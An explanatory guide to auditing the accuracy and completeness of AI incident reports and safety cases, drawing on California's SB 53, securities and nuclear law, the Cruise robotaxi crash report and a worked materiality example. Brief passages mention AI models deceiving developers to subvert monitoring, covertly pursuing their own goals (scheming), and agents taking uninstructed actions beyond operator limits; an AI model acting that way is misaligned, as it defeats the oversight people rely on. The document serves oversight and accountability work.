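# Auditing the accuracy and completeness of AI incident reports and safety cases

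## What incident reports and safety cases are, and what an audit of them asks

Companies that build advanced AI systems also write most of the documents outsiders use to judge how dangerous those systems are. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its limits. The developer usually writes it, for a regulator, an affected party or the public. In a safety case, the author argues step by step from evidence that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Developers write safety cases too, usually before a decision such as whether to release a model. An auditor of either document (the "account") checks whether it is true and complete, and whether any errors or gaps change the conclusion a reader would draw.

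### Incident reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, defines incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying safety or security incident has occurred. It distinguishes this from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments exchange findings continuously, and from incident response, the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The distinction is useful to an auditor because an incident report is a fixed statement that one identifiable party gave to another on a known date, so somebody can later compare it with the facts. An auditor can treat accounts of incidents that developers publish voluntarily the same way.

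The definition of an incident is less settled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a definition for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The agencies' practices are voluntary.

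California's rule is binding and much narrower. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, covers these events:

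- death or injury after someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour;
- death or injury after loss of control of a model;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

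Only the deception clause can apply before anyone comes to harm. When an event does qualify, the notification has four required items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list has no entry for the cause, the date of discovery or the remedy. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, and that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They note that such a summary would leave open how the developer detected the event, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, how soon the company warned the people affected, and whether any of the harm is still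 going on. A notification can therefore meet the four-item requirement and contain no false statements, but still give a regulator very little to act on.

One argument for keeping the first notice brief is that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to meet those deadlines, but the point is sound. It applies more to detailed reports than to California's form, which has no question about root cause. The federal practices leave the detail for later. According to the National Law Review, they call on developers to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and to write a fuller after-action report once they have contained the incident. An auditor will usually find more to check there than in the first notice.

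In California the main reader of a notification is the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page for people filing reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers and members of the public to the same confidential portal. The office must review what developers send, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public gets an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. A notification therefore mostly informs official decisions about whether to investigate, change a rule or seek a fine. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per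 violation. Fuller reports have more users. Hoefer mentions evaluators choosing what to test for, insurers working out which controls reduce risk, and courts deciding whether a failure was foreseeable. A serious enough report might also lead a developer or a regulator to withdraw a system from use.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to older industries such as energy and transport, where companies had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining whether its whole system was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems largely from 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda.

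Usually, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to build, deploy, buy or license the system. According to Buhl and colleagues, the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Evidence that the developer followed good practice is not enough by itself, because the case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

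Many safety cases have a structure known as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or an expert's finding. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, the explanation of why this evidence is a good enough reason to accept that claim. Here is an invented example, for a model called M:

- Claim: M, as offered to the public with its present filters, does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
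- Argument: Amateurs lack expert guidance, so a model that cannot replace such guidance adds little to the risk.
- Subclaim: M cannot replace expert guidance.
- Evidence: In a trial, amateurs using M did no better on the difficult laboratory steps than amateurs using a search engine.

Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, which says that the system is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. The argument can go wrong in several ways. The document may give the wrong result for the trial. The result may be accurate but come from an earlier version of M. The facts may all be right and the argument still weak, if a model can add to the risk in some way other than by replacing an expert. Or the company may have left out a second trial that had a worse result. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater.

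The more ambitious a safety case's claim, the more the case depends on its argument. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No test of a model can directly measure a probability that small, so the case depends mostly on reasoning, which an auditor cannot check by looking up a number. Critics have long complained that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe it does.

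A safety case should also identify the decision it supports, but this is not always clear. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They could not tell whether the company had used the document in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. This matters for an audit because a mistake is more serious in a document that a board relied on than in an exploratory paper.

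### System cards and risk reports

Few public justifications for releasing a model are laid out as clearly as the example above. Barrett and colleagues call Google DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with most. More often the material is in a system card (or model card), which a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and may do so inside a system card. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card mainly provides evidence, and the argument that this evidence shows the model is safe enough may be brief or only implied.

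A risk report, which is a developer's periodic written assessment of the risks from its models, contains more of the argument. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about each model and the protections in place. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company's own experts write the draft. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it and then send it to the board. A report that concludes that the risks are acceptable serves as a safety case whatever its title, though an auditor may first have to extract the claims, arguments and evidence from many pages of prose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,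 the research organisation GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Buhl and colleagues call the policy that sets these rules a safety framework. It is a plan for managing risk across all of a company's models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A safety case that shows the company followed its framework must also justify the framework, by explaining why a model that stays below the chosen thresholds is safe enough.

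### Checking the account, the system or the policy

People use the word "audit" for three activities that examine different things, as model M illustrates. An evaluator tests the system by giving M to a fresh group of amateurs and observing how they do. A compliance inspector checks whether the company ran its trial when its policy required one, and whether the right people approved the results. An auditor of the account examines the sentence about the trial, checking whether the trial happened as described, on the version of M that the company released, and whether the company knew of other results that it should have reported alongside it.

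Whether a system is safe, whether its safety case is accurate and whether the company followed its policy are separate questions. A safety case can be false even if the system is harmless, and an honest one can conclude that a system is too dangerous to release. A company can also follow its policy fully and still publish a misleading report, if the policy didn't require the missing fact. Anthropic has separate procedures for checking the last two questions. Roughly once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and the policy limits that review to procedure. External reviewers of a risk report judge whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong and whether they disagree with its key claims. Their review is much closer to an audit of the report's accuracy and completeness, though they can judge the reasoning without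 comparing the facts with the underlying records.

The following sections cover only the audit of accounts. They discuss testing and compliance only as means to that end, for example when an auditor reruns a test to check a published figure. California law provides for little of this work. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause that requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports specifies no method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before its enactment, lists independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the provisions that legislators dropped to address opponents' concerns. Some outside scrutiny has come by agreement instead. Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-level access in October 2026, according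 to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

### Why self-written accounts need checking

Developers write these accounts because they have the records, the models and the expertise. They also have a stake in the result, since a company gains from releasing a model and may suffer from a report that exposes a failure. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that disclose more will face greater scrutiny than those that disclose less. An account can also go wrong without any such calculation, because the author of a safety case sets out to support a conclusion, and people in that position tend to notice evidence that fits and explain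 away evidence that does not. Barrett and colleagues name both problems, conflicted incentives and confirmation bias, as threats to the quality of safety cases that developers write for themselves. Both are reasons for someone else to check an account, though neither is evidence that a given account is false. The need for checking is greater where readers have few other sources. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes AI companies as the main providers of details about the technology and its risks.

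### The four questions

The auditor first checks whether anything in the account is false or missing. For model M, the auditor compares the reported trial with its records and looks for trials that the company did not report.

The auditor next asks whether the fault changes the conclusion. A wrong date for the trial probably doesn't affect the case for release, but an unreported trial in which M helped amateurs through the difficult steps probably invalidates it. The auditor can answer this without knowing the motive, since an honest mistake can undermine a safety case as much as a lie can.

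The authors' knowledge and motives are a separate question. The person who wrote that M gave amateurs no help may never have heard of the second trial, may have had doubts and not asked, or may already have had the results. The model is equally dangerous in each case, but a regulator deciding on a penalty has reason to treat the cases differently.

Last, an auditor asks who takes responsibility for the account. Anthropic's procedure requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each risk report. The four items that California requires in an incident notification don't include the name of a person who vouches for it.

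## False statements, half-truths and omissions

An auditor may find a false statement, an accurate statement that misleads, or an omission, and each needs different proof. A test log is enough to show that a figure is wrong, but to show that an accurate statement misleads, the auditor has to work out what a reader would conclude from it. US securities law has detailed tests for this because investors sue companies over what their filings left out. Courts wrote those tests for people buying shares, so they apply to AI safety cases only as analogies.

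### False statements and half-truths

A false statement of fact is a definite claim that the facts contradict. Suppose the developer of model M writes that 60 amateurs took part in its biology trial, but the attendance records show 40. The statement is false whether or not the developer knew the correct number. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a higher-resolution television a month earlier, her statement is untrue even if she hasn't heard about it.

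A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. M's developer might write, correctly, that amateurs using M did no better in the trial than amateurs using a search engine. If the developer allowed each participant only ten questions, and the public can ask as many as it likes, that statement will mislead readers about how much M can help the public. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) repeats an older example of a land seller who tells the buyer that two new roads may run near the property but doesn't mention a third that might cut through it.

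A pure omission leaves out information without making any other statement misleading. M's developer would commit one if it published a safety case about biological weapons and said nothing anywhere about M's ability to write malicious software. If the safety case claimed that M was safe for public release in general, leaving out that ability would make the claim a half-truth. In *Macquarie*, the Court illustrates the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

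The distinction decided that case. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a type with close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations body capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. Investors sued for fraud, arguing that a regulation called Item 303 required the company to disclose such known trends. The Court held unanimously that breaking a duty to disclose is not enough under Rule 10b-5(b), the fraud rule the investors relied on. The omission must also make something the company said misleading.

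The investors argued that readers know Item 303 requires companies to list all known trends, so they will take a filing that lists none to mean that there are none. The Court rejected this, partly because it would turn every missing item on a required form into a half-truth, and Congress had already dealt with missing items in a different law. That reason concerns how two statutes fit together, and the investors still seem right about how people read forms. This matters for incident reports, because an official who finds the space for injuries empty will probably assume that nobody was hurt.

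### Opinions and vague claims

The most important sentences in a safety case are often judgements, such as "We believe that M adds little to the risk of an attack". *Omnicare* is about sentences like this. The company, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, but they did not accuse it of lying about what it believed.

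The U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, since a speaker who says "we believe" admits that she could be mistaken. But a speaker who does not hold the opinion makes a false statement about her own belief, as when a chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest while knowing that they rank second. An opinion can also contain a false fact, as when she adds, wrongly, that her company uses a patented technology. And a sincere opinion can mislead people about its basis. Someone who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" in a company's filing expects that the company made a serious legal inquiry and is not ignoring its own lawyers' advice to the contrary.

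By the same reasoning, a reader of M's safety case would expect the developer to have consulted people who understand biological weapons. If the developer consulted nobody, or if its own biologists disagreed and it left this out of the document, the opinion is misleading even if the executives who approved it believed it. An auditor therefore needs to find out how the developer formed its opinion as well as whether the opinion is sincere.

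The Court also said that a company does not have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, because reasonable readers don't expect all the evidence to support it. A company might be allowed to leave out one reviewer's doubts about M, but it would have to disclose a warning from the whole biology team. Omnicare's case was less clear. One of its lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk, but the company had placed some cautions near its statements of belief. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide.

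Some claims are too vague to be true or false. No log could disprove "M underwent rigorous testing", for example. *Omnicare* separates such sales talk from determinate, verifiable statements. It is better for an auditor to record a vague claim as uncheckable than to mark it as accurate merely because nothing disproves it. The auditor should then ask the developer for a replacement that names the test, the model version and the result. If the developer cannot supply one, the auditor has to assess the safety case without that claim.

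### When silence is a fault

No document can include everything, so an auditor needs a reason to count a missing fact as a fault. One reason is that the omission makes a statement in the document misleading. Another is a duty to report the fact, which applies even if every sentence in the document is fair. Section 11 of the US Securities Act, the law at issue in *Omnicare*, covers the omission of facts that a company had to state in the document it files before selling shares, as well as facts needed to keep its other statements from being misleading.

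The US rule for nuclear plants goes further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually known as 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information that plant operators and licence applicants give the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". So an inspector who finds an important gap doesn't have to identify a sentence that the gap made misleading. The next section covers what counts as material. The Commission has kept the same wording in newer rules for reactors, as the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* shows.

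The nuclear rule also requires an operator that identifies information with a significant implication for public safety to notify the Commission within two working days. An operator breaks this requirement only if it has recognised the information as significant. This is a weakness, because an operator that never examines a worrying result has nothing to report. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk is worded more like the securities fraud rule, since it has no general requirement of completeness. The four items that the state requires in incident notifications partly make up for this.

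An omission can also be a fault because someone asked for the missing fact. An author who is asked a direct question knows that the reader wants the fact, so leaving it out is hard to excuse as a choice about emphasis. The same applies to the headings on a form, since the regulator is using them to ask everyone who files for that information.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

All of these reasons apply to a report that Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), filed in October 2023. On the night of October 2, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car did not detect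 her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Much of the public record of what followed comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Together with the order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later issued, it gives this sequence:

- October 3, 3:45 a.m.: a Cruise director posts on an internal channel that the car moved again after the collision. Asked whether the woman was under it at the time, he replies that he believes so.
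- 10:30 a.m.: Cruise briefs NHTSA by video call and does not mention the dragging. The video of the crash keeps freezing. At least two people on the call remembered the presenter pausing it at the impact to take questions and never restarting it.
- 1:40 p.m.: Cruise sends NHTSA the full video, which the agency had requested as the call ended.
- 2:37 p.m.: Cruise files its one-day crash report, without the dragging.
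- October 10 or 11 (the review and the order differ): Cruise files its ten-day report, which repeats the first narrative and adds that there are no updates.
- October 13: an NHTSA official tells Cruise that the agency learned of the dragging only from the video.
- November 3: Cruise files the first report that describes it, after pressure from GM.

Luu, who published detailed notes on the review, reproduces the draft of the one-day report. The draft describes the traffic lights, the Nissan's collision with the woman, and the Cruise car braking and making "contact" with her. It then describes the Nissan driver leaving and the emergency services arriving. A reader would naturally conclude that the Cruise car stayed where it had stopped. Cruise's lawyers and communications director reviewed the draft and made small changes, such as replacing "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting the pedestrian".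 Nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged the woman. The paralegal who wrote the draft did not know about the dragging, but one of the lawyers who approved the draft had called the car's movement the "biggest issue" that morning.

The omission is a half-truth, because the narrative covers the minutes before and after the dragging and gives a false picture of what happened between them. Cruise also breached a duty to report by leaving the dragging out. NHTSA's form, as quoted in its *Consent Order* with Cruise, asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to Luu's notes, NHTSA had also told Cruise before the call that it wanted to discuss how the car moved after the impact. The omission is therefore not a pure one, even on the narrow definition in *Macquarie*. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates since October 3. This was arguably true,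 since Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed the first report, but Cruise was also telling NHTSA that the misleading narrative was still accurate.

Cruise's statements to the press are harder to classify. Its staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. The law firm called this inaccurate, but it is better described as a half-truth, because the car did stop before it moved again and dragged her. The communications team did not know about the dragging when it drafted the line, but according to Luu's notes, it kept using the line after its senior members learned that it was wrong. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, calls the company's uncorrected public statement a "lie by omission". He applies the same standard to Cruise's critics, since "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" leaves out the human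 driver who hit her first and fled. The law firm found that Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting early news stories that had also left out this driver that they told everyone about the driver's Nissan and neglected the rest of what happened.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to accept at least two years of closer oversight. By then it had amended four other reports that lacked necessary details about its cars' part in low-speed crashes. In November it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which allows prosecutors to revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Neither the NHTSA order nor the prosecutors' announcement identifies a false sentence in the crash report. The U.S.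 Attorney's Office says the omission alone made the report "inaccurate and incomplete" given what NHTSA required.

The law firm had been more lenient in its January 2024 review. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators and could not reach some workers whom Cruise had laid off. Smith points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client and had pushed for the correction. The review is still useful to an auditor because many of its findings rest on messages that employees wrote at the time and that made the company look bad.

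### Was the video enough?

Cruise's lawyers drafted a defence of the one-day report for an internal staff meeting. They argued that the report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that the agency had already seen the full video. The second point was wrong, because the video had failed during the call. Cruise could have argued more convincingly that a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would hardly have sent the agency the video. NHTSA had a complete copy about an hour before it received the report, and learned of the dragging by watching it.

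The argument fails as a defence of the report because NHTSA's form required a written description, and a video in a separate file does not correct a misleading one. Anyone who later read the report without the video would be misled. The NHTSA order states that the video arrived before the report, but the agency still maintained that the report broke its rules. Cruise settled, so no court tested that position.

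The video was also a poor way to tell people what had happened. It was 45 seconds long, had no sound, and showed nine camera views at once, only one of which showed the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer told the law firm that he was at a meeting with California's motor vehicle department where colleagues played the video, and that he still didn't know about the dragging when he left. He had been watching the officials' reactions, and the connection was again bad. At a meeting with San Francisco agencies the video played properly, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. People could therefore learn about the dragging from the video, but Cruise's plan depended on the video playing properly and on officials watching closely and asking the right question. Nobody asked at the meeting with the motor vehicle department, and one employee wrote afterwards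 that the company was "kind of lucky".

Cruise staff recalled that the presenter at that meeting mentioned the car going into a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe, controlled stop. The officials probably knew the term, but they would not have learned from it that the car had moved with a person trapped underneath.

The nuclear regulator's Enforcement Policy did not govern Cruise, but it is a useful comparison. Under it, the NRC generally takes no action over an error if the company finds and corrects it before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. If the NRC raises the problem first, it normally takes some action even if the company then corrects the error. Sending the video would not have counted as a correction on any ordinary reading, because Cruise did not point out that its report was incomplete. Cruise did not correct the report in writing until three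 weeks after NHTSA raised the matter.

### Failed runs and buried hazards

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose M's safety case states that M refused all 200 dangerous requests in a test. The figure is correct, but the developer had already run the test four times, and M had failed each time.

If all five runs used the same version of M, the report is a half-truth, because readers will take the result as typical of how M behaves when it was the exception. The pass could be luck, since a model that passes a test only one time in five has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. Leaving out the failures is easier to defend if the developer found a fault after the fourth run, repaired it and tested the new version. The failures then describe a model that the company isn't releasing, and *Omnicare* does not require an author to mention every unfavourable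 fact. But if the developer repaired M by training it to refuse those particular 200 requests, the pass is little evidence of how it would handle others, and readers need to know that. An auditor can't tell which of these happened from the safety case alone, and would need the log of every run with a record of what changed between them.

Now suppose the safety case mentions only in an appendix that M sometimes gives dangerous answers when users write in a less common language, while the main text concludes that the risk is low. A rule like 10 CFR 50.9 would be hard to invoke because nothing is missing from the document. *Omnicare* also requires courts to read a filing as a whole, so a warning elsewhere in it can keep a statement from being misleading. An appendix is better disclosure than Cruise's video because it is in writing and part of the same document.

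Disclosing a hazard only in an appendix can still leave the main text misleading. If the main text reports that M refuses dangerous requests "in all languages tested", the results in the appendix show that the statement is false. If it reports only the English results and does not refer to the appendix, a careful reader may reasonably think that only English raised any question. The auditor should also find out what the decision-makers received. If the company's board saw only a ten-page summary, it relied on an account that omits the hazard.

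## When an error is material to the conclusion

Most long documents contain mistakes, and an auditor has to decide which ones matter. An error is material if it is important enough to affect the decision the document is meant to inform. US courts use two main tests for this. One is to correct the document and see whether its conclusion still follows. The other is to ask whether the error could have influenced the person relying on the document. Courts developed these tests for search warrants, citizenship applications and share sales, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The tests usually give the same result, but an error can be material under one and not the other.

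### The correction test

The correction test comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a police search. In 1976 a woman in Dover, Delaware, told the police that a man with a knife had assaulted her at home, and she described his clothes. Two detectives suspected Jerome Franks and wanted to search his apartment. To get a warrant, they had to show "probable cause", a good reason to expect that the search would turn up evidence of the crime. They swore in a written statement (an affidavit) that they had personally spoken to two of Franks's colleagues at the youth centre where he worked, and that these colleagues had said he usually wore clothes like the attacker's. The police got their warrant and found similar clothes and a knife, which prosecutors used at his trial.

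Franks's lawyer said that the colleagues would testify that neither detective had interviewed them. They might have talked to another officer, but what they told that officer was "somewhat different". The trial court refused to hear them, and Delaware's highest court ruled that a defendant could never challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and set out a procedure:

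1. The defendant points to the particular statements that are false and offers evidence, such as sworn statements from witnesses.
2. The court sets those statements aside and reads the rest. If the rest still shows probable cause, the challenge fails.
3. If it does not, the court holds a hearing.
4. If the defendant proves the falsehood at the hearing, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use what the police found.

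The defendant must also show that the police lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. A later section covers this requirement, which matters for blame. In Franks's own case, a judge who struck out the colleagues' statements would still have had the woman's description of her attacker and a remark mentioning her surname that Franks allegedly made while in custody over a different assault. The Supreme Court sent the case back to Delaware without deciding whether the disputed statements were false.

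Lower courts later extended the test to omissions. They add the missing facts to the affidavit and ask whether it would still show probable cause. One federal appeals court puts a heavier burden on defendants who rely on omissions, because police officers cannot write down everything they learn in an investigation.

Like these courts, an auditor of a safety case can strike out what is false, add what the author left out, and judge whether the conclusion still follows. A half-truth usually needs only an addition. For example, suppose the developer of model M reports that amateurs gained nothing from using it, but omits that each of them could ask only ten questions. The auditor adds this limit and reassesses the argument.

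### The influence test

Under the other test, the auditor leaves the document as it is and considers how the error could affect a reader. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government sought to revoke a man's citizenship because he had given a false date and place of birth. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation is material if it was "predictably capable of affecting" the officials' decision. The government had not shown that the true date and place were relevant to whether he qualified for citizenship, or that they would predictably have led officials to other relevant facts.

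The second point is useful to an auditor because an error that looks trivial can hide an important one. A wrong version number in M's safety case, for example, is material under *Kungys* if the correct number would have led a reviewer to discover that the developer had tested an older model.

An error can be material even if it misled no one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that false testimony may be material without having influenced or misled the proceeding.

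The standard is higher for information that a company leaves out of documents for its shareholders. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a lower court had treated every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important as material. The U.S. Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The Court also said, in words that the law firm Proskauer quotes in a note on a later case, that the missing fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". Almost any fact might interest somebody, so under the lower court's standard, a company that feared being sued over omissions could fill its documents with trivia.

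In the later case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of side effects should not count as material unless they revealed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected that rule. By the same reasoning, M's developer could not leave out a few alarming failures merely because they were too rare to pass a significance test.

*Kungys* is the closer comparison for a document that a developer sends to a regulator. The Court noted in that case that lower federal courts had consistently applied the same influence test to federal laws against false statements to officials. A court interpreting California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk might therefore start from that test, though federal precedents on other statutes would not bind it.

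### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate the correction test. Suppose the developer of a model, M, will release it only if the probability that it has a certain dangerous capability is at most 5%. Before testing M, the developer asks biologists to estimate that probability, and their estimates average 20%. M then passes a test that 90% of models without the capability pass. Because some models with the capability also pass, the developer gives the test to 20 models known to have it and reports that two passed, or 10%.

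To see what the pass means, imagine 1,000 models like M. Of the 200 that have the capability, 20 pass. Of the 800 that do not, 720 pass. That makes 740 passes, of which 20 are dangerous models, or 2.7%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

This is below 5%, so the safety case concludes that the company can release M. Now suppose that an auditor checks the records and finds one of these problems:

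- **Weak testing.** The testers spent a day on each of the 20 dangerous models but only an hour on M. When they spend an hour on each of the 20, ten pass, so the rate that applies to M is 0.5.
- **A miscount.** Three of the 20 dangerous models passed, not two, so the rate is 0.15.
- **Missing experts.** The developer asked ten biologists but averaged only eight of them. The other two each gave an estimate of 45%, which raises the average to 25%.

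| What the auditor corrects | Probability before the test | Rate at which dangerous models pass | Probability after M passes | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.10 | 2.7% | Yes |
| Weak testing | 20% | 0.50 | 12.2% | No |
| Miscount | 20% | 0.15 | 4.0% | Yes |
| Missing experts | 25% | 0.10 | 3.6% | Yes |
| Miscount and missing experts | 25% | 0.15 | 5.3% | No |

The weak testing is material by itself. The miscount and the missing experts would not change the conclusion separately, but together they push the result over the limit. An auditor who tested one correction at a time, restoring the original figure before the next, would wrongly conclude that the case for release still held.

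In odds, the 5% limit is 1 to 19 and the developer's original result is 1 to 36, so errors can multiply the odds by almost 1.9 before the result reaches the limit. Correcting the miscount multiplies them by 1.5, and adding the missing experts multiplies them by about 1.33. Either correction alone keeps the result within the limit, but together they double the odds and push it over. A safety case with a narrow margin can therefore fail because of several errors that each look minor.

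An auditor also has to correct mistakes that made M look more dangerous than it is, because correcting only the errors that favour the developer would bias the audit. If four of the 20 dangerous models had passed, the result would be 5.3% and the conclusion would no longer hold. But if the developer had also overstated the biologists' average, which was really 15%, the result would be 3.8% and the conclusion would still hold.

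The example also treats a rate measured on 20 models as if it were exact. The result reaches the limit once about 19% of dangerous models pass. Even if that were the true rate, two or fewer out of 20 would pass about a quarter of the time. The original safety case was therefore weaker than its 2.7% suggested, even before the auditor found any errors, and it should have included that uncertainty.

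### When the tests disagree

The miscount is immaterial under the correction test because, at 4.0%, M still qualifies for release under the developer's rule. It is probably material under the influence test, because a regulator who learned that dangerous models passed 50% more often than the developer had reported could reasonably ask for more testing before agreeing to anything.

The tests can also disagree the other way. Suppose the safety case reports a pass rate of 0.1, but the developer has sent the regulator a clear memo giving the correct figure, 0.5. Correcting the safety case overturns its conclusion, but the error may not have changed the total mix of information because the regulator already had the true figure. This defence has the same weakness as Cruise's argument about the crash video, since a board member who sees the safety case without the memo would still get the wrong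 answer.

A fixed limit can also hide how much is at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) was about a company that publicly denied merger talks while holding them. Merger talks often come to nothing, so the Court held that their materiality depends on both the probability that the merger will happen and how much it would matter to the company if it did.

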